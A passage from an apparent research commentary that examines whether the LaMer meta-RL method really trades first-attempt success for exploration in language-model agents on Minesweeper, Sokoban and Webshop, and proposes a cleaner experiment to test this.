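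The exchange was worthwhile under LaMer's objective. If success on the second attempt counts for 60% and success on the third for 36%, LaMer scores 60.4 in Minesweeper against 53.8 for ordinary RL, and 79.5 against 74.3 in Webshop. The ordinary RL agent's strategy would be better if the discount factor per attempt, here 0.6, were below about 0.36 in Minesweeper or 0.33 in Webshop.

But LaMer may have scored lower on first attempts because it had a third as much practice at them, not because it was gathering information. To give both methods the same number of attempts in training, Jiang and colleagues used 24 separate attempts per task for ordinary RL and eight sequences of three for LaMer. All 24 of the RL agent's attempts were therefore first attempts, compared with eight of LaMer's.

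Jiang and colleagues varied the cross-episode discount, training a separate model for each value. Success after three attempts was highest at intermediate values such as 0.6 in Sokoban and Webshop, and at 0.9 in Minesweeper. They say a higher discount encourages more exploration, but they report only success rates for these models. We can't tell from success after three attempts whether models trained with a higher discount gave up more reward on the first attempt. Even if they did, this would be between-agent scaling, because each discount had its own model.

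They also measure exploration by how much the model's actions vary when it plays the same task repeatedly. Actions varied most before training, least after ordinary RL and somewhere in between after LaMer. Yet the untrained model solved only 6.8% of Sokoban tasks, 4.5% of Minesweeper boards and 1.4% of shopping tasks on its first attempt. Actions can vary because the model chooses at random, so this measure doesn't show how much success LaMer gave up for information either.

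The published prompts do not include the number of attempts left. The model can recognize a first attempt because it has no earlier reflection to read, but it can't tell whether more attempts will follow. An experimenter could add that number, train the model on sequences of different lengths, and compare its first attempts when it has one attempt in total with those when it has three. Bauer and colleagues ran the same comparison on AdA and found no difference. If LaMer succeeded less often on the first attempt when more attempts remained, lack of practice could not explain the difference, because the same model would make both kinds of first attempt.
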